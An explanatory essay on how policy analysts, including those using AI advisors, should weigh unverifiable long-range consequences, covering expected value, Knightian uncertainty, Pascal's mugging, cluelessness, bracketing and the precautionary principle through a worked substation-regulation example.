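# Standards of evidence for unverifiable long-range consequences in AI-assisted policy analysis

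## What makes a predicted consequence unverifiable, and what a standard of evidence must decide

Policy analysis means predicting what a proposed law, rule or programme would do, and recommending for or against it on that basis. Some predictions rest on experiments or long records. Others concern effects that nobody will be able to confirm until long after the decision, if ever. A standard of evidence is a rule for handling the second kind. It settles how well supported a predicted effect must be before it may influence the recommendation, how much the effect should then count, and which side loses if the evidence is too thin. Regulators, judges and philosophers have long argued over such rules. The argument now also concerns AI advisors, which are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to write in answer to a request), or systems built on them, that help prepare or make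 a policy recommendation.

### Cost-benefit analysis and expected value

In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists a policy's good and bad effects, puts a money value on each where possible, describes the rest in words, and compares the two sides. US federal agencies have had to consider costs and benefits for certain large regulations since the 1970s, and the main requirement today comes from Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993. A regulatory impact analysis is the official document that estimates a proposed rule's costs and benefits. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) that the term is broader than "cost-benefit analysis", because the document may also compare the cheapest ways to reach a fixed goal or show who gains and who pays. Agencies' decisions typically also depend on statutes and the administration's priorities.

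The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews these analyses, and its primer for agencies, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, lists the steps. The agency describes the need for the rule, defines a baseline (the world as it would be without the rule), sets a time horizon, and identifies the alternatives and their consequences. It then puts numbers and money values on the effects, discounts future ones (reduces them to their present value), and evaluates whatever it could not quantify. Two of the early steps bear on distant effects. The baseline is a prediction about a world that nobody will see if the rule passes. A time horizon of thirty years excludes an effect in year sixty before anyone has looked at the evidence for it.

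Few effects are certain, so analysts commonly use expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. With outcomes worth v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Suppose a levee costs $4 million and would prevent a flood that does $100 million of damage. If the flood has a 10% chance of coming during the levee's lifetime, the expected benefit is $10 million and the levee is worth building. This calculation gives the same answer whether the 10% comes from a century of river records or from a guess.

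### Why some predictions cannot be checked

An unverifiable consequence is a predicted effect that nobody can check in time to inform the decision, either because it lies too far in the future or because nobody could isolate its cause. The planned nuclear waste store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada is an extreme example of the first problem. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, as in force in August 2026, requires the Department of Energy to project radiation doses for one million years after disposal.

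A predicted effect can also occur on time and still be impossible to attribute to the policy. *From Laboratories to Language Models*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, gives the example of US export controls on semiconductors. If China catches up with Western chip manufacturing within five years, everyone will see it. But it may still be hard to say how much the controls hastened the result, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them, however long they wait.

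The remaining obstacle is a lack of comparable cases. A medical trial uses a comparison group of patients who did not take the drug to estimate what would have happened to the others without it. The same article points out that a good experiment also tests for interfering factors the experimenters never thought of, and that outsiders can often check an experiment with less work than it took to run. Analysts of sanctions or wars have only a few past cases, which differ from one another and are often badly recorded.

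The shortage of cases is probably the most important of these obstacles, since a good supply of cases can make up for the other two. A life insurer that sells coverage to a twenty-year-old makes a prediction about the next sixty years. It cannot check that prediction before it sets the premium, but it can check its method against the deaths of very many earlier customers. Policy analysts often lack a comparable record of past cases.

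### Risk, uncertainty and the quality of the evidence

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", for chances that someone can measure, and "uncertainty", for those that nobody can. He also distinguished three ways to arrive at a probability. We can calculate the chances of a die from the die itself, or count how often houses of a certain kind burn down. The third way is what he called an estimate, made where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer works through the figures as well as he can, but his situation is so particular that no table of similar decisions will give him the chance that he is wrong.

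Knight saw "all gradations" between the insurer's fire risks and a wholly singular judgment. Nothing is absolutely unique, he wrote, and anyone can form a class of cases by accepting a loose enough idea of similarity. A policy analyst who wants a number can therefore nearly always find some class of past events to take it from, and the real dispute is then whether that class is a fair one. Later writers use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the evidence does not support any single set of probabilities, and many long-range policy effects lie at that end of the scale.

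He also insisted that people who act on an estimate make two separate judgments, "the formation of an estimate and the estimation of its value", so they judge both how probable something is and how good the evidence for that probability is. Knight used an urn of red and black balls for a similar purpose. Suppose one person has counted the balls and found equal numbers, another has looked in briefly and thinks the colours are about even, and a third knows only that the urn contains both colours. Asked for the chance of drawing red, all three may answer 50%. Now someone draws ten balls, putting each one back and mixing, and all ten are red. The third person has good reason to raise the estimate for the next draw, but the person who counted has no reason to change it. A cost-benefit table that prints only the percentage hides this large difference in how much each person knew.

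Knight went further and called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that such a judgment is correct. Whether or not he was right, the practical problem is that estimates and measured frequencies are both written as fractions between zero and one, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone which it is.

### An invented case

Suppose an agency proposes a rule that sets one common design for the control equipment in electricity substations. Utilities would buy and maintain the equipment more cheaply, and the agency has measured the net benefits at $300 million in present value. An objector then submits a speculative scenario, a described chain of events leading from the policy to an unverifiable consequence. It has four steps:

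1. Nearly all utilities adopt the common design.
2. The rival designs, and the engineers who understand them, disappear.
3. A flaw in the common design goes unnoticed for decades.
4. In 60 years the flaw causes a blackout across the country, with a loss of $100 billion.

For simplicity, assume that without the rule this loss would not occur. The scenario comes true only if every step does, so its probability is the product of the four steps, each taken as the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened:

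P(scenario) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

If each step has a 50% chance given the one before, the scenario has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 30% chance, the probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. A disagreement that looks modest at any single step becomes a nearly eightfold difference in the final probability. Before discounting, the expected loss is $6.25 billion on the first assumption and $810 million on the second.

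No available data can show whether 50% or 30% is the better estimate. The blackout is sixty years away, and nobody will see the same country both with and without the rule. The analyst could look at other industries that settled on one design and later regretted it, but would have to decide which industries resemble substations, and different selections could easily support either figure. The scenario's wording doesn't help either, because "the rival designs could well disappear" is a natural way to describe a chance of 50% or 30%.

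### Admission, weight and burden of proof

The agency has three decisions to make about this scenario, and analysts and their critics easily confuse them. The first is the admission threshold, the least evidence a predicted effect needs to enter the analysis. The second is weight, which is how much an admitted effect counts in the recommendation. The third is the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if the evidence is insufficient.

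The Yucca Mountain standard is useful because it settles each of them separately, for a forecast that nobody will live to check. On which effects to admit, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the Department of Energy to leave out events with an estimated chance below one in 100 million per year, whatever damage they would do. An event just under that limit still has almost a 1% chance of happening over a million years. The Department must also leave out changes in society, human biology and technology, and assume that people will go on living as they did when it applied for its licence. Such changes are not improbable over a million years, so they are presumably excluded because no one has any basis for projecting them. But the Department may not exclude an important factor simply because it is hard to quantify precisely.

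A standard of evidence must decide how much weight to give a projection as well as whether to admit it. Suppose that 95 of 100 projections for some year give a dose of 1 millirem (a unit of radiation dose) and the other five give 1,000. An analyst who reports the median will write 1 millirem, and one who reports the mean will write about 51. Both have admitted the five high projections, but these have no effect on the median and account for nearly all of the mean. The Code of Federal Regulations prescribes the mean, and the choice can decide the outcome, since the limit for the first 10,000 years is 15 millirems a year. In ordinary regulatory analysis, an agency may even admit an effect by describing it in words, yet add nothing to the total for it.

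A standard of evidence must decide who bears the burden of proof. According to an archived consumer page from the FDA, the US regulator of food and medicines, a drug maker must prove a drug safe and effective before selling it. The manufacturer of a dietary supplement is responsible for its safety but needs no approval, and once the product is on sale the agency must show that it is "unsafe" before restricting it. A substance whose long-term effects nobody has studied would therefore be kept off the market as a drug but allowed as a supplement, even though the possible harm and the evidence are the same. At Yucca Mountain the burden lies with the Department of Energy, which must show a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the limits before it can get a licence. The regulation defines this as less than absolute proof, on the ground that absolute proof about the far future is impossible.

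In the substation case, the outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof. The rule goes ahead if the objector must show that the scenario has a probability of several per cent, and falls if the agency must show that the probability is negligible, because neither side can meet its burden. An analyst who enters the scenario as zero because it is "unproven" has put the burden of proof on the objector, while presenting that decision as one about how much weight the scenario should get.

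### What AI advisors change

Until recently, a person had to write the scenario. That took time and some knowledge of substations, which probably kept the number of scenarios low. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, writes that language models can now produce great quantities of prose "at the push of a button", and that agencies already report using them in rulemaking. Ascher, a lawyer, adds that how convincing a model's text sounds is only loosely related to how accurate it is, and that models will usually write a weak but presentable argument if asked.

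Without a threshold for admitting scenarios, the expected-value sum depends on who asks for more of them. An opponent of the substation rule can ask an AI advisor for ten scenarios, each ending in a different $100 billion loss and each with a 30% probability at every step. Their expected losses add up to $8.1 billion before discounting, against measured benefits of $300 million. A supporter can likewise ask for ten scenarios in which the rule prevents a disaster.

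An AI advisor can produce numbers as easily as stories. It will put a percentage on every step if asked, and it could also derive one from simulations. *From Laboratories to Language Models* suggests that researchers could run thousands of simulations in which language models play the people in an organisation, and compares these to experiments on mice, which give a preliminary test of an idea before anyone relies on it for humans. If 62 of 1,000 simulated histories ended in a blackout, the advisor could report a probability of 6.2%. This figure resembles Knight's fire statistics, except that the model generated the cases being counted, and how closely they resemble the next sixty years is again an estimate.

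Analysts can also use the same tools to challenge weak scenarios. An AI advisor can search for objections that the analyst missed, and Ascher recommends asking a model the same question more than once, because differing answers reveal uncertainty and matching answers give some confidence. This advice is sensible for questions about existing law or published research, but less helpful for the substation scenario, where ten matching answers may only repeat an assumption common in the model's training text.

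Ascher also proposes that agencies should not use a model's output where checking it would take as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch. A reviewer of the substation scenario can check its sources, its multiplication and whether each step is physically possible, but no amount of effort would let the reviewer determine whether the steps should be assigned a probability of 50% or 30%. A strict reading of the principle would therefore exclude the model's probability from the analysis. But a human engineer's estimate for the same steps would be no easier to check, and an agency that excluded both would have no estimate for an unprecedented disaster.

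## What decision theory says about remote and improbable consequences

In an expected-value calculation, however small a probability is, a large enough loss can outweigh everything else in the analysis. A one-in-a-million chance of the substation scenario would cancel the rule's $300 million of measured benefits if the scenario ended in 30 million deaths, valued at $10 million each. At one in a billion, it would take 30 billion deaths. That is more than the number of people alive, but for a scenario that ends in human extinction, the total can be that high if the analysis includes the generations who would never be born. Decision theorists disagree about whether to accept this result, and about what to do when nobody can say what the probability is.

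### Enormous stakes at tiny probabilities

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. The best-known version is a short dialogue, Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with many times the money. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, and Pascal replies that he would trust so large a promise much less. So the mugger claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

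In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to commit to a probability before he heard the stake. An analyst who, out of modesty, gives every scenario a probability of at least one in a million makes the same commitment, and whoever writes the next scenario can choose a loss large enough to outweigh the low probability. The argument also works without the mugger's claims of magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub who wants a pint relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how slightly our everyday actions might affect it.

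Philosophers call the view that such gambles are worth taking "fanaticism". In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) includes the half that matters most to regulators, which is that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Few people find fanaticism attractive, but *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for it. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain with bednets or fund research that has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research. He admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuition about small probabilities. He cites experiments in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

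His main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Most people would swap a certain good outcome for a 99% chance of one ten times as good. They would then make the same kind of swap again, accepting 99% of the new probability for an outcome ten times better still. After 2,000 such swaps, the chance of getting anything is below one in 500 million. Anyone who prefers the original certainty must either refuse one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

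In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a sequence of this kind to show that every theory has one of three faults. A reckless theory gives up any sure good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. A timid theory passes up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A common way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that each extra good life counts for less the more good lives there have been. But then the choice between two charities today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect. Russell describes this argument of Beckstead and Thomas's as one from "strange dependence on space and time".

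The simplest response is to ignore very small probabilities. Wilkinson names Bradley Monton among the philosophers who propose this, and traces the idea to d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century. The Yucca Mountain standard has such a cutoff for improbable events, and precautionary policy has a closely related de minimis requirement that a harm be plausible enough before precaution applies. A cutoff is easy to apply, but it ignores a disaster just below the line while fully counting one that is only slightly more probable. The result also depends on how the analyst describes events. Splitting a 1-in-1,000 disaster into a thousand equally likely versions, by date and place, puts every version below a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. An agency could apply the cutoff to whole types of event instead, but then it has to decide what counts as a type.

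In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) sought a more principled line between ordinary and Pascalian cases, using stochastic dominance. On this theory, one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argued that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. The philosophical question is therefore still open, but it concerns probabilities far below those in most policy disputes. A substation scenario with a 0.8% chance would pass any cutoff designed to exclude Pascalian cases, but the difficulty is that nobody knows whether 0.8% is right.

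### Unknown effects that cancel, and those that do not

Every choice also has effects that nobody has thought of. Greaves's *Cluelessness* begins with a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's movements by a few seconds. Some of them conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which child they conceive. That child's whole life is then among the effects of the good deed. Such effects don't fade with time or reliably cancel out. If someone takes 10,000 steps of equal length, each forward or backward at random, they end up about 80 steps from the start on average, and this distance keeps growing as the walk gets longer. The good deed therefore has roughly an even chance of making the world worse.

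Unforeseeable long-range consequences do not change how the expected value of helping an old lady compares with that of walking past her. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exact counterpart in which walking past her does. No evidence favours either story, so the two get equal probabilities and contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and regards it as harmless.

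The reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. James Lenman had rejected this principle in an earlier paper because its general form contradicts itself. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red is one half if we list "red" and "not red", but much less if we list every colour. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors also need some even-handed starting point to interpret a medical trial, and nobody thinks they should stop interpreting trials for that reason.

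Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one option to be better, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. In Greaves's example, a bednet that saves a child's life also affects the size of the population for decades, and that effect might well be larger than the benefit to the child. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would help. These arguments are not symmetrical, and an inconclusive debate is no reason to assign each side a probability of 50%.

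The substation rule has effects of both kinds. It will change which engineers meet and marry, but an analyst can leave that out because the same could be said of having no rule. The scenario of a shared flaw has no such counterpart, since without the rule there is no common design. Interchangeable parts and a larger pool of trained engineers should shorten blackouts, which counts in the rule's favor. But the evidence for these benefits is different from the evidence for a shared flaw, so the analyst cannot simply assume that the two cancel out.

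### Credal sets and the maximality rule

One response to complex cluelessness is to settle on a best guess, and Greaves grants that this may be correct. The alternative she explores is to use a credal set, the set of all probability assignments that the evidence leaves open. Using a set avoids the arbitrary choice of a single number. If the evidence fits both 30% and 80%, reporting 55% overstates what anyone knows.

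A credal set needs its own decision rule because it gives each option a range of expected values. The maximality rule permits an option unless some alternative is better on every probability assignment in the set. Greaves also considers a restrictive rule, which permits an option only if no alternative is better on any assignment.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor chooses between the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a child's life (worth 10 units), and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which could grant a sick child's wish (worth 1 unit). Future generations get 50 units if the world's resources last and −100 if they run out.

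| Donation | Child who benefits | Future, if resources last | Future, if resources run out | Chance that resources run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | 50 | −100 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Make-A-Wish | 1 | 50 | −100 | 0.3 |

The wish leaves the chance of depletion at 0.3, so its expected value is

1 + 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−100) = 6.

Saving a life might increase the population and so the pressure on resources. If p is the chance of depletion after this donation, the expected value is

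10 + (1 − p) × 50 + p × (−100) = 60 − 150p.

That is 15 when p is 0.3 and −60 when p is 0.8. The malaria charity is better if p is below 0.36 and worse if p is above it. Since the credal set contains both kinds of assignment, maximality permits either donation. The restrictive rule forbids both, so it doesn't help a donor who has to do something with the money.

The range is 75 units wide, and the foreseeable difference between the charities is only 9. Many real choices probably look like this once distant effects are included. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argued on such grounds that maximality is in tension with many of the priorities of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given money or time. A defender of maximality can answer, as *Should you go with your best guess?* does, that the rule permits so much because the goal of improving the whole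 future is so ambitious, and that an unwelcome result is no reason to invent more precise beliefs.

### Bracketing

Most people would still send the money to the malaria charity, because they would ignore the distant future. Kollin and colleagues turn this habit into a theory called bracketing. The donor sets aside those for whom it is unclear which option is better, and chooses what is better for everyone else. Without the future generations, the comparison is 10 against 1.

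The published numbers need a small change to give this result. When p is 0.3, future generations do equally well under both donations, and for every higher value they do worse if the money goes to malaria. The wish is therefore clearly the safer donation for them, so the theory does not allow us to set them aside. The argument works if saving a life might also reduce the risk of depletion, so that p runs from, say, 0.2 to 0.8. The malaria charity's expected value then runs from −60 to 30. The part that concerns the future runs from −70 to 20, compared with a fixed 5 for the wish, so it is unclear which donation is better for future generations. This matters for policy because bracketing removes an effect only when its direction is in doubt, so an effect that is clearly harmful stays in the analysis even if its size is unknown.

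Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of bracketing. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each person separately, drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined comparison is clear. One of their examples, with names added here, shows the difference. Suppose nobody knows anything about the bias of a coin. Option A gives Ann 1 unit for certain, and gives 10 more to Ben if the coin lands heads or to Cat if it lands tails. Option B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 to Cat on heads or to Ben on tails. It is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cat, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann's outcome and picks A. But B produces 20 units however the coin lands, and A produces 11. Top-down bracketing picks B because the comparison is clear for the three of them together,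 and Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

Both versions can rank options in a circle. In another of the authors' cases there are two people, and again a coin of unknown bias:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2, heads | Person 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The comparison between A and B is unclear for person 2, so A beats B because it is better for person 1. B beats C for the same reason. But C is better than A for person 2 whether the coin lands heads or tails, by enough to outweigh person 1's loss, so C beats A. Someone with these preferences who faces a series of trades may accept a slightly worse version of A at the start, even though they could have kept A without giving anything up.

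In reply, the paper applies bracketing to whole plans instead of single trades. The chooser first discards any plan that involves picking something worse than an available alternative on every probability assignment, with everyone counted, and then uses bracketing to choose among the rest. In the series of trades above, the plans that end in B and in C survive, and bracketing selects the one that ends in B, so the worse version of A is never chosen. This seems to answer the charge of throwing away value, but it doesn't remove the circle. An agency that compared three alternative rules two at a time could still reach a different answer depending on where it began. The paper also says that its version may not be the best and may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information.

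### The case for counting distant effects

Bracketing generally favours near-term benefits, because people usually know less about what would help distant generations. Longtermists, who hold that our effects on the far future matter most, resist this. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form of the view, which holds that far-future effects are what make an option best or nearly best. They argue that if the future may contain vastly more people than the present, even a small change in those people's prospects has a very large expected value.

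Greaves and MacAskill consider credal sets, but they doubt that any reasonable set is wide enough to upset their conclusion. In a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, they write that no reasonable set contains an assignment on which work to reduce the risks of AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. If so, that work does better than most alternatives on every admissible assignment, and even maximality would recommend it. Kollin and colleagues call this unjustified confidence, because attempts to prevent disasters can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals may weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics may help someone build a bioweapon. Both sides could accept the same decision rule, but they disagree about whether the evidence rules out the work doing harm.

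Another objection to longtermism is that our influence fades. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this with a constant yearly chance that some outside event wipes out whatever difference an action made. If that yearly chance is 1%, the difference has a 55% chance of lasting 60 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If it is 0.1%, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the value at stake is the same every year, the expected total is inversely proportional to the yearly chance, so cutting that chance to a tenth multiplies the total by ten. If humanity spreads through space and the value at stake grows with the cube of time, the same cut multiplies the total by 10,000.

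Tarsney finds that expected value tends to favour longtermism, but that on some plausible views of the world most of that value comes from small probabilities that influence lasts extremely long and the future is extremely large. A person who rejects Pascal's mugging may also have to reject this part of the case for longtermism. A pure time preference, which counts welfare for less because it comes later, would also reduce the value assigned to distant effects. But it would not remove cluelessness, since people can be more clueless about some near effects than about some distant ones.

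### The unawareness argument and the replies of 2026

The broadest argument for cluelessness starts from the possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) presents it in three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason. Third, our understanding of any action's total consequences is that coarse. It follows that concern for the total good never justifies preferring any action to any other.

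DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the unknown considerations cancel out, because each newly discovered consideration tells us something about those still missing, and thinkers who try to improve the far future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. The argument does not affect other grounds for action, such as honesty and compassion. It also does not cover every prediction, since DiGiovanni accepts intuitive comparisons, at a given scale, where people understand the mechanisms deeply and have a record of consistent success in similar cases. Many of a regulator's short-term estimates could meet both conditions, but a sixty-year blackout scenario would have difficulty meeting either.

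In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026) describes a choice that depends on a proposition X, about which we know so little that its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. One option saves 100 lives if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither gamble has a higher expected value than the third option at every probability X might have. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X. This gives people a reason not to choose the third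 option even if they are clueless, meaning that they can't settle on precise probabilities. In general, under standard assumptions, if an option is not best on at least one assignment of probabilities, some random mixture of the other options has a higher expected value on every assignment. Thornley concludes that clueless people should choose an option that is the single best on some assignment in their credal set (the set of assignments that represents their beliefs), and suggests using the probabilities they would give if forced to name some.

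The practical side of the proposal is weaker. Thornley argued that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish can never be best, because we would not rank it above both $4.99 and $5.01 however long we reflected. A reader pointed out in the comments that an option can fail to beat its neighbours without being worse than them, and Thornley agreed that the test fails. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that being best on one assignment is very weak support for an option, since the same option may look terrible on another.

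Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, shared second prize and attacks maximality directly. Suppose an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, lies between a minute loss and a gain of one million. Maximality permits doing nothing. Then a trivial piece of evidence turns the minute loss into a minute gain, and suddenly the action is required. Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. If neither is better on every assignment, the degree is

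(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range).

If A ranges from −1 to 100 and B from −100 to 1, the result is 99 ÷ 101, or 0.98 in favour of A, but under maximality neither option is preferred to the other.

The formula does not always agree with common sense. In the repaired donation example, the malaria charity's value ranges from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15 and a half-width of 45. Make-A-Wish has a fixed value of 6. The formula favours Make-A-Wish to a degree of 21 ÷ 45, or 0.47, which reverses the result of bracketing. Clifton also objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can change which one the formula favours. Vinding replied that this may be acceptable and that the formula is only one example of a graded rule. The criticism of maximality's sudden jumps is strong whether or not the formula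 is sound, but a regulator could not easily defend a method that lets an irrelevant uncertainty reverse a recommendation.

Other replies question the standard of proof. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the argument to radical scepticism, because if we gave up every belief we could not prove to a determined doubter, we would have almost none left. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler suggests starting from a case where the comparison is obvious, such as a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, and adding realistic uncertainties one at a time to see where the comparison becomes arbitrary. This exercise would also help policy analysts see which assumption their recommendation depends on.

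### The substation rule under each approach

Suppose the engineers agree that each of the four steps in the blackout scenario has a 20% to 50% chance of happening, given the steps before it. The scenario's probability is then between 0.16% and 6.25%, and the expected loss before discounting is between $160 million and $6.25 billion, against benefits of $300 million. For each position, the table gives the implied admission threshold and weight, and the verdict if the agency can only adopt or reject the rule.

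| Position | What it admits | How much it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, including fanaticism | Any effect with a probability above zero | Probability times size | Reject, at a best guess of 30% per step |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Effects above a cutoff | Probability times size | Reject, unless the cutoff is above 0.81% |
| Maximality | Every probability the evidence leaves open | Decides the matter only if all assignments agree | Either is permitted |
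| Thornley's rule | Every probability the evidence leaves open | Probability times size, on any one assignment | Either is permitted |
| Vinding's formula | The whole range of expected values | By the middle of the range | Reject, to a degree of 0.95 |
| Bracketing | Effects whose direction is clear | Probability times size, for the people who remain | None, because present and future people conflict |
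| Unawareness argument | No estimate of total consequences | None | None on impartial grounds |

Several of these verdicts depend on the engineers' lowest and highest estimates. If they raise the lowest from 20% to 25% per step, the smallest expected loss becomes $391 million, and maximality requires rejection instead of permitting either choice. Vinding's formula depends mostly on the highest estimate, which almost entirely determines the middle of the range. If an objector persuades the agency to keep 60% per step in the set, the worst expected loss roughly doubles, to $13 billion.

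Supporters of the rule could also exploit bracketing. As described, the scenario is bad for future people on every assignment, so they stay in the analysis. But if a supporter made it plausible that interchangeable parts would save those same people more than $160 million, the direction of the total effect on them would be in doubt. The agency would then have to set the whole effect aside, including the possible $6.25 billion loss. The rule would go ahead on its measured benefits, although nobody had shown that the blackout was any less likely.

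## How plausible a harm must be before precaution applies

Environmental and health regulators often rely on the precautionary principle, which tells them to act against some possible harms before anyone has proved them real. It does not require them to add up all the consequences of a decision. Part of its appeal comes from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos and lung disease. Regulators often disregarded possible harms of this kind because nobody had proved the causal connection, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The principle does not settle how much evidence, short of proof, should be enough.

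### The Rio and Wingspread statements

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, applies to any threat of harm to human health or the environment. It calls for precautions even if the causal links are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

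Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, read Rio as a rule about arguments, which stops people from citing missing proof to defend inaction but does not tell a government what to do. Someone who wants a precaution must presumably still show that there is a threat of serious damage and that the measure is worth its cost. Rio therefore lightens the burden of proof but leaves it on those who want the precaution. Wingspread shifts the burden to the proponent of an activity, who must show that the activity is safe once it raises a threat of harm, much as a US drug maker must show that a drug is safe before selling it.

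Suppose the agency applied each statement to the substation rule. Under Rio's wording, the agency could not dismiss the objection merely because the objector had failed to prove that the blackout will happen. The objector would still have to make a case that the threat is serious and that rejecting the rule is worth giving up $300 million. Under Wingspread, the agency would have to show that a common design is safe for sixty years. It has no way to do that, so the rule would fail once the objector raised a credible threat.

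### Three conditions and a limit on the remedy

Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, divide the principle into a damage condition, an evidence condition and a remedy. If the damage is bad enough and the evidence good enough, the remedy follows. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these parts a tripod and treats all three as adjustable, which allows different versions of the principle.

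| Version | Damage condition | Evidence condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Causal links not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| A version from Steel | A catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity |

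Rio and Wingspread both say that proof is unnecessary, but neither sets a minimum level of evidence. Sandin and colleagues found this gap in most formulations of the precautionary principle. Sweden's chemicals law of 1985 was a rare exception, requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation" before precaution applied.

Steel adds a rule of proportionality, which matches the remedy to the plausibility and severity of the threat. The rule has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

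### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The consistency test is Steel's answer to the best-known objection to the principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions such as Rio's but rejects a strong version, under which regulators must act against any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option could cause harm.

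One of Sunstein's examples is a US proposal to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Higher water bills could also lead people to switch to private wells with more arsenic in them. The expense may also do harm, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost. On those figures, the stricter limit would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year, which could be more than it prevents.

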